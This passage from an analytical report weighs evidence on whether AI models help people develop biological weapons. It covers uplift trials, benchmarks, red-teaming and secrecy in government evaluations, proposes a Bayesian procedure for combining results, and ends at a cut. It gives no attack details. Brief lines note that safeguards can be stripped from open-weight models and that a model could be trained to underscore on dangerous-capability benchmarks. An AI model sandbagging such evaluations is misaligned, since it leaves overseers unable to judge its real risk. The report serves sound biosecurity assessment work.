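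The National Academies' findings cannot be used to dispute AISI's, because the committee assessed design tools and AISI assessed chatbots. However, the two are becoming harder to separate. The committee thought AI agents might reduce the practical knowledge an attacker needs, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that agents can now operate specialised tools for less skilled users. A conclusion about design tools alone therefore covers less of the risk than it did in March 2025.

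### What the American evaluations leave out

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards, so it is especially important to know how much dangerous help the model could give without them.

CAISI's biology test measured how often models answered sensitive questions and how much detail they gave. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did. CAISI measured detail by counting relevant keywords, and it states that the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". An answer that used the right vocabulary but gave the wrong instructions could therefore get full marks.

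The result shows that GLM-5.2 answers questions about sensitive biology more readily, but not that its answers are more accurate. CAISI also found that the model's general ability was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models that gave novices large gains in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. GLM-5.2 might therefore help novices with similar tasks, though a direct test in biology would be better evidence than this inference from general ability.

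Other CAISI evaluations have a similar gap. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber security, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used a general science benchmark that combines biology with physics and chemistry. Neither evaluation is designed to measure how much a model would help someone misuse biology.

The American government may have better evidence that it has not published. According to the National Academies, the White House issued a memorandum in October 2024 telling agencies to plan classified evaluations of whether AI could create or worsen chemical and biological threats. It also told the Department of Energy to set up a pilot project for such tests. The lack of a public result on uplift is therefore not evidence that the government never looked for one.

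Earlier that year, the Department of Homeland Security had warned that wide access to AI "may create novel risks" by making attackers better at planning and carrying out attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), which quotes this warning, opens with the stronger statement that AI "can make it easier" to deploy such weapons. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that the department finished its report in April and published it later.

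Three months before the department finished its report, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk at that time. The two statements are compatible, because the commission was describing existing models and the department was describing a possibility. But the commission's reason, that models provided no information beyond what was already on the internet, was weak, because a model could still help someone learn that information faster, as a tutor does.

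### Two opposite readings

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) shares the commission's conclusion. This review, by researchers from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, found the research immature and often speculative, and concluded that existing models did not pose an immediate risk. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), first released in June 2025 and published in final form a year after the review, argues the opposite. Both papers assess models available by late 2024, so progress in AI cannot explain most of the disagreement.

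Peppin and colleagues found four studies of whether chatbots help people plan or research an attack. The earliest had no control group using only the internet. RAND's 2024 trial and OpenAI's trial found no significant effect, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving enough detail to judge the result. One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies. Deloitte acquired it in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's trials, so one firm may have had a large influence on both the early and the later evidence.

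These studies were too weak to establish either safety or danger. Peppin and colleagues recognize that the studies were weak, but go too far in concluding that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. They also write that every study with an internet control group found a non-significant increase, but the RAND teams with chatbots scored slightly lower than those without, and the review's own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

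Peppin and colleagues' stronger argument is that information is only an early part of the work. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent, and no study had linked better information to success at those later stages. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

That number offers limited reassurance. If AI brought one in every 100,000 of five billion adults up to the same level, the total would rise from 30,000 to 80,000.

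Brent and McKelvey identified what they call "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They report that the models gave accurate guidance, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

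This evidence is most like expert red-teaming and, like it, does not measure how much a newcomer would gain. The title's claim that AI increases the risk therefore depends on a further premise about what people can do with written instructions.

RAND's 2024 trial, the paper by Brent and McKelvey, and the benchmark analysis by Ellison and colleagues are by different teams using different methods, and RAND as an institution has not changed its position. Brent and McKelvey's paper belongs to a series that RAND uses for perspectives on policy questions.

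### Whether words can convey laboratory skill

The two papers disagree about whether people can learn the practical skills from words. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that weapons development requires tacit knowledge. Peppin and colleagues consider specialist training critical and describe the need for a deep understanding of laboratory methods as one of several formidable barriers.

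This premise largely determines how much the computer-based evidence should count. If good written instructions are enough, AISI's protocol-writing trial comes close to measuring whether novices could do the work. If they are not, the trial measures only the first part of a long project, and large gains in it may make little difference to the outcome.

To support their view, Brent and McKelvey describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise, along with past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person could learn difficult chemistry without formal training, but not how often such people succeed, because those who gave up rarely become case studies. Working from instructions may also be harder with living cells and viruses than with chemicals.

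Peppin and colleagues have little direct evidence on the point either. The sources they cite for the barriers date from 2013 and 2014, too early to cover today's chatbots.

The later trials support each paper on some points and contradict it on others. Peppin and colleagues found that chatbots gave no significant help with information and planning. That no longer holds for newer models, since Anthropic's trial of acquisition planning, Zhang and colleagues' trial and AISI's protocol-writing trial all found substantial gains. Peppin and colleagues also warned against inferring laboratory success from better information. That warning has held up well, because Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completing the core laboratory tasks.

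That laboratory trial's results are hard to reconcile with Brent and McKelvey's argument. If words were enough and models supplied the right ones, many more participants with AI should have finished. SecureBio and RAND's later analysis of the transcripts found that the models often gave incorrect advice, even though most of them were newer than the three that Brent and McKelvey had tested. This finding and Brent and McKelvey's could both be true, because experts ask more precise questions and can correct a model's mistakes, advantages that a novice who has to rely on the model would lack.

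The incorrect advice also kept the trial from properly testing the premise, because people who follow bad instructions may fail even if good ones would have been enough. The participants' preference for YouTube suggests that some skill may be hard to put into words but easy to show on video, and both papers' accounts of the problem barely allow for that.

A better test would give novices a harmless task and randomly assign them expert-verified instructions, a chatbot, or a teacher in the room. If the novices with verified instructions did nearly as well as those with a teacher, Brent and McKelvey would be largely right, and more accurate models would probably help novices much more. If the novices with verified instructions did little better than those with a chatbot, more accurate text alone would not remove the barrier. The result may also differ between techniques.

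### Weighing conclusions when results are secret

Some of the evidence that could settle these disputes may already exist. In the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio wrote that assessors keep key evidence confidential to prevent misuse, including information about malicious actors, the obstacles they face, and some safety assessments of AI models. Outsiders can therefore examine much of the evidence on what models can do, but much less on who might use them for an attack.

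AISI sensibly does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, but it did publish an odds ratio and interval for its protocol-writing trial. It could probably also publish the missing figures from its laboratory studies without revealing dangerous details.

AISI also leaves out the names of models and companies, which keeps attention on trends but makes double counting hard to detect. AISI tests some models before release, and developers sometimes describe outside testing in their own reports. A reader who finds similar results in an AISI report and a developer's report cannot tell whether they come from the same test.

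When a government publishes nothing about a model, what outsiders can infer depends on how it chooses which results to publish. As an invented example, suppose an outsider knows that an agency has tested a model and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the results were alarming. If the agency publishes 80 per cent of reassuring results but 20 per cent of alarming ones, silence should raise the outsider's estimate to 50 per cent. If it publishes both kinds equally often, silence should not change the estimate.

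Agencies rarely announce such policies, and silence can have mundane causes. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders were indecisive. Outsiders would have been wrong to take that delay as a sign of danger. The official adds that the American and British governments later published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, within days, so delays of months are not inevitable.

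Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling why an official conclusion is stronger than the public evidence for it. The agency may have seen alarming results that it cannot share, or it may be more cautious than its critics. The National Academies avoided this problem by using only unclassified information, so readers can check the committee's reasoning, but the committee had to leave the assessment of real attackers' intentions and resources largely to others.

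Independent reviewers with security clearances could partly solve this problem. They could examine the secret results and state publicly whether those results support the agency's conclusion, and whether the public evidence alone would have led to the same conclusion. Outsiders would then know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust, without learning any dangerous details.

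## A procedure for combining the evidence

An assessor can work in five steps so that others can check how the evidence led to the conclusion. These steps extend Hardy and colleagues' three-step method for food safety. The extra steps deal with the breadth of the question and the many results that share a source.

### Step 1: Split the claim

The claim that AI helps people develop biological weapons is too broad to check. One study may look at novices looking up facts, and another at trained biologists planning an experiment. The assessor therefore splits the claim by user and by outcome, which may be finding information, writing a plan, completing a laboratory step or completing the whole process. Hardy and colleagues suggest arranging such narrow questions in a tree and answering them from the bottom up to the main question.

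*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses a diagram to show why AI's effect depends on the user. The diagram places a ladder between each person and serious harm, with some rungs already in place, some that AI can add, and some still missing. A rung that AI can supply is of little use to a biologist who already had it, or to a novice who still lacks the next five.

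Which outcome a study measures matters just as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon of an unreleased model. The researchers defined in advance who could take part, which threats were in scope and how large a gain would count. In the biological part, 139 people with little training in biology wrote plans with the model, without it, or first without it and then with it. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better for 19 per cent of the plans written with its help. Yet by the study's standard, the model-assisted plans were not materially better than those written with the internet alone.

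The table shows the most direct public evidence for eight narrow claims.

| Outcome | Novices | Trained biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Zhang and colleagues | OpenAI's 2024 trial |
| Writing a plan | AISI's protocol-writing trial; Gupta and colleagues | Anthropic's virology protocol trials |
| Completing a laboratory step | Hong and colleagues | No published trial |
| Completing the whole process | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

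An assessor can fill the gaps only by extrapolating from other cells, and the conclusion should make clear where that happened.

### Step 2: Grade reliability and relevance

The assessor then grades each study's reliability and, separately, its relevance to each narrow claim. One overall grade would not work because relevance varies by claim. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, is highly relevant to claims about novices doing laboratory work but barely relevant to claims about biologists writing plans. Its reliability also depends on the question, since it is good evidence about a fivefold effect but poor evidence about a modest one.

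*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials rest on different assumptions about the attacker. A benchmark has no user, so it comes closest to representing someone who can get everything useful out of a model. A red-team of virologists represents a skilled user, and a trial with novices represents people who may not know what to ask.

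*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a useful checklist for trials. Reliability covers whether AI caused the difference between the groups and whether the estimate is precise enough. Relevance covers whether the outcome captures the skill in question and which people, tasks and models the result applies to. The guidelines treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model, not about AI in general.

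Grades of high, medium and low are enough if each comes with a reason. AISI's protocol-writing trial, for example, might get a medium grade for reliability, because its interval is fairly narrow but AISI did not explain how it graded the protocols. Its relevance would be high for claims about novices writing plans and low for claims about novices doing laboratory work.

### Step 3: Group results that share a source

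Results that look separate may depend on the same model, dataset, funder or document. OpenAI's o3 was scored on SecureBio's virology test and was also available to participants in the trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues. A mistake in that test's answer key would affect every result based on it, including SecureBio's best-known finding, several figures in developers' reports and part of the results of Zhang and colleagues.

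Some researchers also worked on more than one of these publications. Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio helped write both the STREAM reporting standard and the paper by Zhang and colleagues. Luca Righetti is an author of STREAM and a senior author of the trial by Hong and colleagues. Researchers who work together may share assumptions about which tasks matter, though such overlap is normal in a small field and is no sign of bias.

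To find overlaps, the assessor lists the model, dataset, funder and source document for each result, then groups results that share an important one. A developer's statement that it "could not rule out" a danger belongs in the same group as the tests behind it. The assessor then judges how much each overlap matters. Two results that share a dataset can be nearly duplicates, but a shared funder matters less if the researchers registered their design in advance and judged the results blind.

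Statistics can help where many models have taken the same tests. Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying abilities explained 77 per cent of the variation between models. Scores on two of the benchmarks, both about refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. These benchmarks measure how safely models behave rather than what they know about biology, but *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that most general tests of models early in their training track a closely aligned ability.

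*AI Cartography* (2026) sets out a model that could measure the overlap between biology benchmarks. It divides each result into three parts:

result = a × general ability + b × ability specific to that benchmark + error

The weights a and b show how much each kind of ability contributes to a benchmark score. If general ability explained 70 per cent of the variation in scores on a biology benchmark and the specific ability only 20 per cent, a high score would mostly mean the model was good at tests in general. A second benchmark with the same weights would add little new information.

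### Step 4: Combine the results

For standalone evidence, meaning results that each bear on the same narrow claim, the basic rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the assessor sees the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could give novices dangerous help, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The model then passes a benchmark that dangerous models pass three times as often as harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds are multiplied by 3 and rise to 0.75, which is a probability of 43 per cent.

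If the model passes three such benchmarks and the results are independent, the assessor multiplies the ratios to get 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the probability rises to 87 per cent. But if all three benchmarks measure the same ability, the second and third passes add almost nothing, and the combined ratio stays close to 3.

The general rule is to ask how probable each new result is given the results already counted. Suppose that, among models that passed the first benchmark, 95 per cent of dangerous ones and 90 per cent of harmless ones would also pass the second. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 95/90, or about 1.06.

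Most real cases lie between independence and complete overlap. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair has correlation r, three results with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 3 raised to the power of 3/(1 + 2r).

| Correlation between benchmarks | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 87 per cent |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 57 per cent |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 47 per cent |
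| 1 | 3 | 43 per cent |

Whether two benchmarks double count the same evidence depends on how their scores correlate among equally dangerous models. Scores can rise together across all models because both benchmarks track a real danger, which is not double counting. It is double counting if harmless models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the other, for example because both reward general exam technique. Estimating this correlation requires knowing which models are dangerous, so in practice the assessor has to try several values for it.

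#### Weak relevance and null results

A low grade for relevance should pull the likelihood ratio towards 1, the value at which a result changes nothing. Suppose a good result on a proxy task has a 90 per cent chance if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false, a ratio of 9. But the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the proxy has nothing to do with the real task, in which case a good result is as likely as not either way. The ratio then becomes

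(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3

Doubts about relevance have removed most of the force of a seemingly strong result.

Null results need the same treatment. The trial by Hong and colleagues had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. It therefore had about a 64 per cent chance of finding no significant effect if AI doubled the odds, compared with about 95 per cent if AI had no effect, so that finding is only about 1.5 times as probable with no effect as with a doubling. The numbers of participants who finished are somewhat stronger evidence for no effect over a doubling, at about 2.6 to 1, so an assessor should use them instead of the significance result.

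Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials with a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. A null result from such a trial would be 19 times as probable if AI had no effect as it would be if AI had an effect of that size. They also ask researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls within limits chosen in advance. The laboratory trial would pass the upper-limit part of this test if the limit were fivefold, but fail if it were twofold.

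#### Several stages

Evidence about different stages of a project has to be combined in another way. The chance of completing the whole project is

P(success) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

Each term after the first is the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier stages will complete the next one. Multiplying the average success rates across all participants instead would have underestimated how many people finished the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks.

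The next table uses invented numbers for a project with five unnamed stages. Each percentage is the chance that someone who reaches a stage will complete it.

| Stage | Without AI | AI helps greatly with one stage | AI helps modestly with every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| E | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Whole project | 0.006% | 0.024% | 0.046% |

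In the third column, AI raises the chance of completing stage A by 60 percentage points, which would be a striking result in a trial. The chance of completing the project rises fourfold but is still only about 1 in 4,000. In the last column, AI multiplies the chance of completing each stage by only 1.5. A small trial would probably miss a gain of that size, but the chance of completing the project rises more than sevenfold.

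An assessor should report both the ratio and the absolute change, because the same change can sound alarming as "four times as likely" and trivial as "0.018 percentage points". How much the change matters depends on the number of attempts and the harm each success would cause. The expected number of successes rises from 0.0006 to 0.0024 with ten attempts, and from 0.6 to 2.4 with 10,000.

The formula also needs a rule about retries. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of getting through stage D on each try has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A trial with a short deadline can therefore make a stage look much harder than it would be for an attacker with time to retry.

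### Step 5: State the conclusion and what would change it

Hardy and colleagues advise assessors to report the range of answers that remain possible and how probable each one is. Assessors should reduce the range to a single answer only if decision-makers have agreed how much support an answer needs, because the support needed depends on how much risk they will accept.

For a hypothetical model, an assessor might estimate a 70 to 90 per cent chance that it helps novices write substantially better plans, based mainly on two trials of a similar model. The assessor would add that the estimate would fall below one in three if a new trial with a 95 per cent chance of detecting such a gain found none. Someone who disagrees can then dispute the two trials, the claim that the models are similar, or the arithmetic.

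Confidence is different from probability. Two assessors may both put the probability at 60 per cent, one after studying ten good trials and the other on a hunch. The next trial should change the second assessor's estimate much more. Stating what would change the conclusion conveys this difference better than a label such as "moderate confidence".

The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues also calls for developers to report whether they registered such conditions in advance and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. Governments and international panels could report the same information in their own assessments.

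### How results age

If people gain from using one model, they will usually gain from stronger models too, provided they have the same access, because models seldom lose useful knowledge from one generation to the next. A reader of SecureBio's post on the evidence hierarchy concluded that, once one model has been shown to provide uplift, the question about its successors is whether their safeguards hold.

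A finding that one model gives no uplift becomes a weaker guide with each new generation, because a later model may have the missing ability. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a model gives no meaningful uplift, and thinks that each new generation has a 20 per cent chance of gaining the ability if the last one lacked it. Suppose also that models never lose the ability. After three generations, the assessor should be only 46 per cent sure that the newest model gives no uplift. If the assessor had instead been 90 per cent sure that the first model did give uplift, they should be about 95 per cent sure that the newest one does.

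Experiments in another field show how quickly this can happen. METR (2026) had found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025 (interval 2 to 39 per cent longer). In a new experiment that began in August 2025, ten of the same developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (interval 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 47 new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less.

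The second experiment also became harder to run as the tools improved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size. Biology trials could have a similar problem if people become unwilling to spend weeks in a control group without AI.

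Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", partly because newer systems add specialised tools and easier interfaces. The control group's success rates depend on the people, the tasks and the laboratory, so they should stay useful for as long as researchers can still find novices who work without AI.

Positive findings can also become outdated. A company may add safeguards that block the help a trial measured. If ordinary search engines start to give the same help, uplift over the internet shrinks, even though just as many people succeed with the model. If a positive result was a fluke, later improvements in models do not make it true.

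*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that the evidence behind a decision goes out of date at different rates, and that some fast-changing systems may need a new assessment within weeks. An assessor would do better to name an event that reopens the question than to set a fixed expiry date, which would be simple but crude. One such event is the release of a model that scores well above the one in the trial.

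### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio calls benchmark results that predict uplift "correlates of uplift". Such results could reduce the need to repeat large trials. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use a correlate of protection, such as the level of certain antibodies in the blood, to estimate whether a vaccine will work without waiting to see who falls ill.

Researchers would first search a trial's records for points where a model's advice helped participants succeed or led them into a mistake. They would then find or write benchmark tasks that test the same ability. If one model's advice helped people avoid a common error and another's did not, the two models' scores on those tasks should also differ. The comparison of older and newer models by Rodriguez and colleagues is a first step toward this.

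With a constant term added, the regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is

U = β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the uplift, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a number that researchers estimate from past trials. As an invented example, suppose there is one benchmark, U is measured in percentage points, β₀ is −20 and β₁ is 0.5. A model that scores 50 would then raise people's success rate by 5 points, and one that scores 70 would raise it by 15. If the predictions were typically wrong by 10 points, the forecast for the weaker model would be of little use.

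The method needs much more data than anyone has published. With two benchmarks, the equation has three unknown values of β, so almost any three trials would fit it perfectly even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine uplift ratios for biological tasks, but these come from five reports and cover four tasks. The ratios are also noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a 2.1-fold uplift in one of Anthropic's trials of acquisition planning and 1.5-fold in another.

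A usable correlate would require:

- uplift results for several models, weak and strong, on the same task and against the same control condition
- every model's scores on the same benchmarks, with the same safeguards and tools as in the trial
- records detailed enough to connect people's successes and failures to the models' advice
- further trials, which researchers leave out of the calculation and use only to test its predictions

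The cheapest way to get the first of these may be one large trial that randomly assigns people to one of several models or a control group. With six models and 75 people in each group, including the control group, the trial would need 525 people. Gupta and colleagues analysed work from 527 participants across four kinds of weapon, so recruiting on that scale is possible for planning tasks. A laboratory trial of that size would be far more expensive.

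Overlap between benchmarks also makes the estimates of their separate β values less precise. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9, the margins of error on these estimates are about 2.3 times as wide as they would be if the benchmarks were uncorrelated. Researchers could avoid this by combining similar benchmarks into one score before fitting the equation.

Even a benchmark that has tracked trial results well may not predict them for the models that matter most. The newest model often scores higher than any model in past trials, so the forecast has to extend beyond the data. SecureBio warns that usefulness can jump once a model crosses some threshold, as happened with AI coding tools, and a straight-line forecast would miss such a jump. A developer could also train a model to score lower on the benchmark without making it less useful to an attacker.

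In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with a higher risk of death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. Correlates of uplift could mislead in a similar way, so clearing a model on a forecast alone would be risky, but they are promising for deciding which new models most need a trial.

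### Objections to explicit rules

An assessment should use ranges for the prior probability and the likelihood ratios, because multiplying guesses to get a single figure, such as 43 per cent, gives false precision. If the prior probability is between 10 and 30 per cent and the combined ratio is between 2 and 6, the resulting probability is between 18 and 72 per cent. That is enough to decide the matter for someone who would require safeguards at any probability above 5 per cent, but not for someone whose threshold is 50 per cent.

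In a sensitivity check, the assessor changes one judgement at a time, or leaves out one group of results, and recalculates to see how much the answer changes. In the example with three benchmarks, treating them as independent instead of completely overlapping raises the answer from 43 to 87 per cent. If the overlap is complete, raising the prior probability from 10 to 30 per cent moves the answer from 25 to 56 per cent, which is a smaller change. Further work on how much the benchmarks overlap would therefore be more useful than further argument about the prior.

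An assessor who distrusts numbers altogether can follow the same steps in words. The rules might be that benchmarks testing the same ability count as one result, that a small trial without a significant effect is weak evidence against a modest gain, and that strong evidence about one stage does not support a strong conclusion about the whole project. Hardy and colleagues accept words for intermediate steps and for uncertainties that nobody can quantify, but prefer numbers for the final answer because words are ambiguous. Using words loses some precision but still prevents the worst errors, such as counting one benchmark result three times.

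*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* favours descriptions of how people use AI over formal tests. An assessor does not have to convert these descriptions into numbers. They can help the assessor grade relevance, and the search for correlates of uplift depends on them.

Another objection is that grades and thresholds hide value judgements. Three publications do set very different standards. Gupta and colleagues count a gain as material only if it is at least 10 per cent of the scale, remains significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, and appears both when people write a new plan and when they revise an old one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires a P value below 0.005 for new causal claims. Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections for multiple tests, because missing a real danger is worse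 than raising a false alarm.

Suppose a model improves new plans by 15 per cent of the scale, with a P value of 0.02, but does not help people revise old ones. Gupta and colleagues would report no material uplift, while Vaccaro and colleagues would want the result treated as a possible danger. Both read the data correctly but disagree about whether it is worse to miss a real danger or to raise a false alarm.

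Explicit rules let readers see such judgements, though they do not remove them. Assessors can also keep the estimate separate from the decision by publishing the size of the gain with its uncertainty interval and leaving officials to choose the threshold. Where a grade is open to dispute, two people with different views can each grade the studies before seeing the other's grades. If both sets of grades lead to the same conclusion, the dispute does not affect it; otherwise, readers can see which judgement the graders disagree on.

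The most serious objection is that publishing the reasoning could help an attacker. An assessment that names the stage where AI helps most, or the obstacle that still stops most people, would show the attacker where to direct their effort. Assessors can publish the reasoning with the stages unnamed and only a range for each group of evidence. An independent body of the kind McCaslin and colleagues recommend for benchmark details could check the full version.

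Outsiders would then have to trust that body on the hidden parts, and they could not suggest evidence about a stage they cannot identify. They could still check the arithmetic and whether the assessor had counted any public result twice. For a few questions, even the structure may reveal too much. In those cases, assessors should keep the whole analysis private and say publicly that they have done so.

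## Which conclusions would change

Each row of the table below is a claim that AI helps people do something better than they could with the internet alone. A "workflow" means the three core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which are far less than a weapons project would require. "Weak" evidence should move an assessor's estimate only slightly, and the table shows whether it supports the claim or counts against it.

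The trials column includes trials that companies ran. The last column covers only companies' decisions, their accounts of how people use their models, and demonstrations such as OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, in which GPT-5 worked on improving a laboratory method over several rounds of experiments.

| Claim | Benchmarks | Uplift trials | Expert red-teaming | Developers' reports |
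|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices gain information | Weak, for: the virology test | Supports: Zhang and colleagues | Weak, against: SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | Silent |
| Novices write better plans | Weak, for: Liu and colleagues | Supports: AISI; Anthropic, May 2025. Opposes: Gupta and colleagues | Weak, against: SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | Silent |
| Novices do better at single laboratory steps | Weak, for: the virology test | Weak, for: Hong and colleagues | Silent | Silent |
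| Novices complete a whole workflow more often | Weak, for: the virology test | Weak on a doubling, opposes a fivefold gain: Hong and colleagues | Silent | Silent |
| Trained biologists plan better | Weak, for: Liu and colleagues | Supports: Anthropic, November 2025 and April 2026. Weak, for: OpenAI, 2024 | Weak, for: SecureBio on GPT-5.5; Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 | Weak, for: Anthropic's five cases |
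| Trained biologists do better in the laboratory | Weak, for: the virology test | Silent | Silent | Weak, for: OpenAI on GPT-5 |

Every cell marked "supports" comes from a trial in which people worked at a computer. Benchmarks provide weak evidence at best because no human user takes part in them. Developers' reports add no evidence about novices because a company that says it "could not rule out" a danger is relying on tests that other columns already cover.

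The bottom row is nearly empty. OpenAI's exercise with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether the model's ideas worked. It did not measure how much biologists gain from using such a model, which would require a comparison group.

### How far the support depends on one source

A simple check is to remove everything one organisation produced and see which claims still have support. SecureBio wrote the virology test and helped write both ABC-Bench and the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Without its work, no trial would support the claim that novices gain information. Without Anthropic's work, the claim that trained biologists plan better would rest on OpenAI's 2024 trial, which was too small to detect a moderate gain.

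The claim that novices write better plans with AI would still hold if either AISI's or Anthropic's evidence were removed, because each ran a trial that supports it. No other claim has a trial from both.

The laboratory trial is also partly connected to the other evidence. Hong and colleagues thank staff at SecureBio, RAND and six AI companies for help with its design and operations, though blinding and registration make it unlikely that their help affected the result.

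*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, agrees with the main pattern in the table, concluding that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It relies on the same two trials of February 2026, so it adds an opinion about the evidence but no new evidence.

The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell culture task and did not find it. Their estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with a wide margin of error. But nearly everyone in the trial had little experience, so it could not compare novices with people who had completed a biology degree.

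### Five conclusions, revised

The next table restates five conclusions. The first four come from the reports, and readers often infer the last from companies' decisions.

| Original conclusion | Sharper version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI can give "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet alone (Bengio and colleagues) | AI gives people substantially more help than the internet with technical questions and written plans. No published trial has shown that it raises completion of laboratory work. | Scope |
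| Evidence of real-world uplift is "mixed" (Bengio and colleagues) | The trials of 2024 could not detect a moderate gain. Most trials published since May 2025 found large gains in computer-based work. The one large laboratory trial ruled out only a very large gain in completion. | Confidence |
| Some barriers that limit risky research to specialists are eroding (AISI) | Finding information and writing a feasible protocol are becoming easier for non-experts. Whether laboratory work is becoming much easier remains open. | Scope |
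| No available tool can design a new virus from scratch (National Academies) | A tool has generated a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria. This does not establish the same ability for viruses that infect people. | Direction, for one kind of virus |
| Developers added safeguards, so their models are probably dangerous | Three developers thought a danger close or likely enough to act on. None published a probability. | Confidence |

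#### "Substantially more" help

Bengio and colleagues said larger studies were needed, and the trials by AISI and by Zhang and colleagues partly meet that need. An assessor can therefore be more confident now about information and planning than Bengio and colleagues were in the 2026 edition. The laboratory rows don't support extending that confidence to physical work.

"Information" is also a slightly misleading word for what people gained. Participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues most often rated explanations of concepts as the most useful help, followed by finding information. Yet an automated analysis of their answers found signs of a corrected major error about 37 percentage points more often when people had AI. It found no significant change in how often people explained things or did research independently. If the analysis is correct, models helped partly by catching mistakes,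 which a search engine does not do.

The revised conclusion would weaken if laboratory staff tried plans from both groups and found them equally unworkable. A single trial could change the statement about laboratory work if it were large enough.

#### "Mixed" evidence

Much of the apparent conflict between the trials comes from differences in the models they used and the outcomes they measured. The early RAND and OpenAI trials used models from 2023, and the laboratory trial measured a different outcome, so none of them contradicts the large gains in later computer-based trials.

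Gupta and colleagues found that an unreleased Amazon model did not materially improve novices' biological plans. This still conflicts with AISI's finding that AI greatly raised novices' odds of writing a feasible protocol. The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring, and a moderate gain might not have met Gupta and colleagues' strict standard. Giving both tasks to people using the same model would show which of these differences matters most.

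"Mixed" is therefore still an accurate description of the evidence on novices' plans, but it fits the evidence on computer-based work as a whole less well than it did in February 2026. Assessors who use the word should say which outcome they mean.

#### A British and an American conclusion

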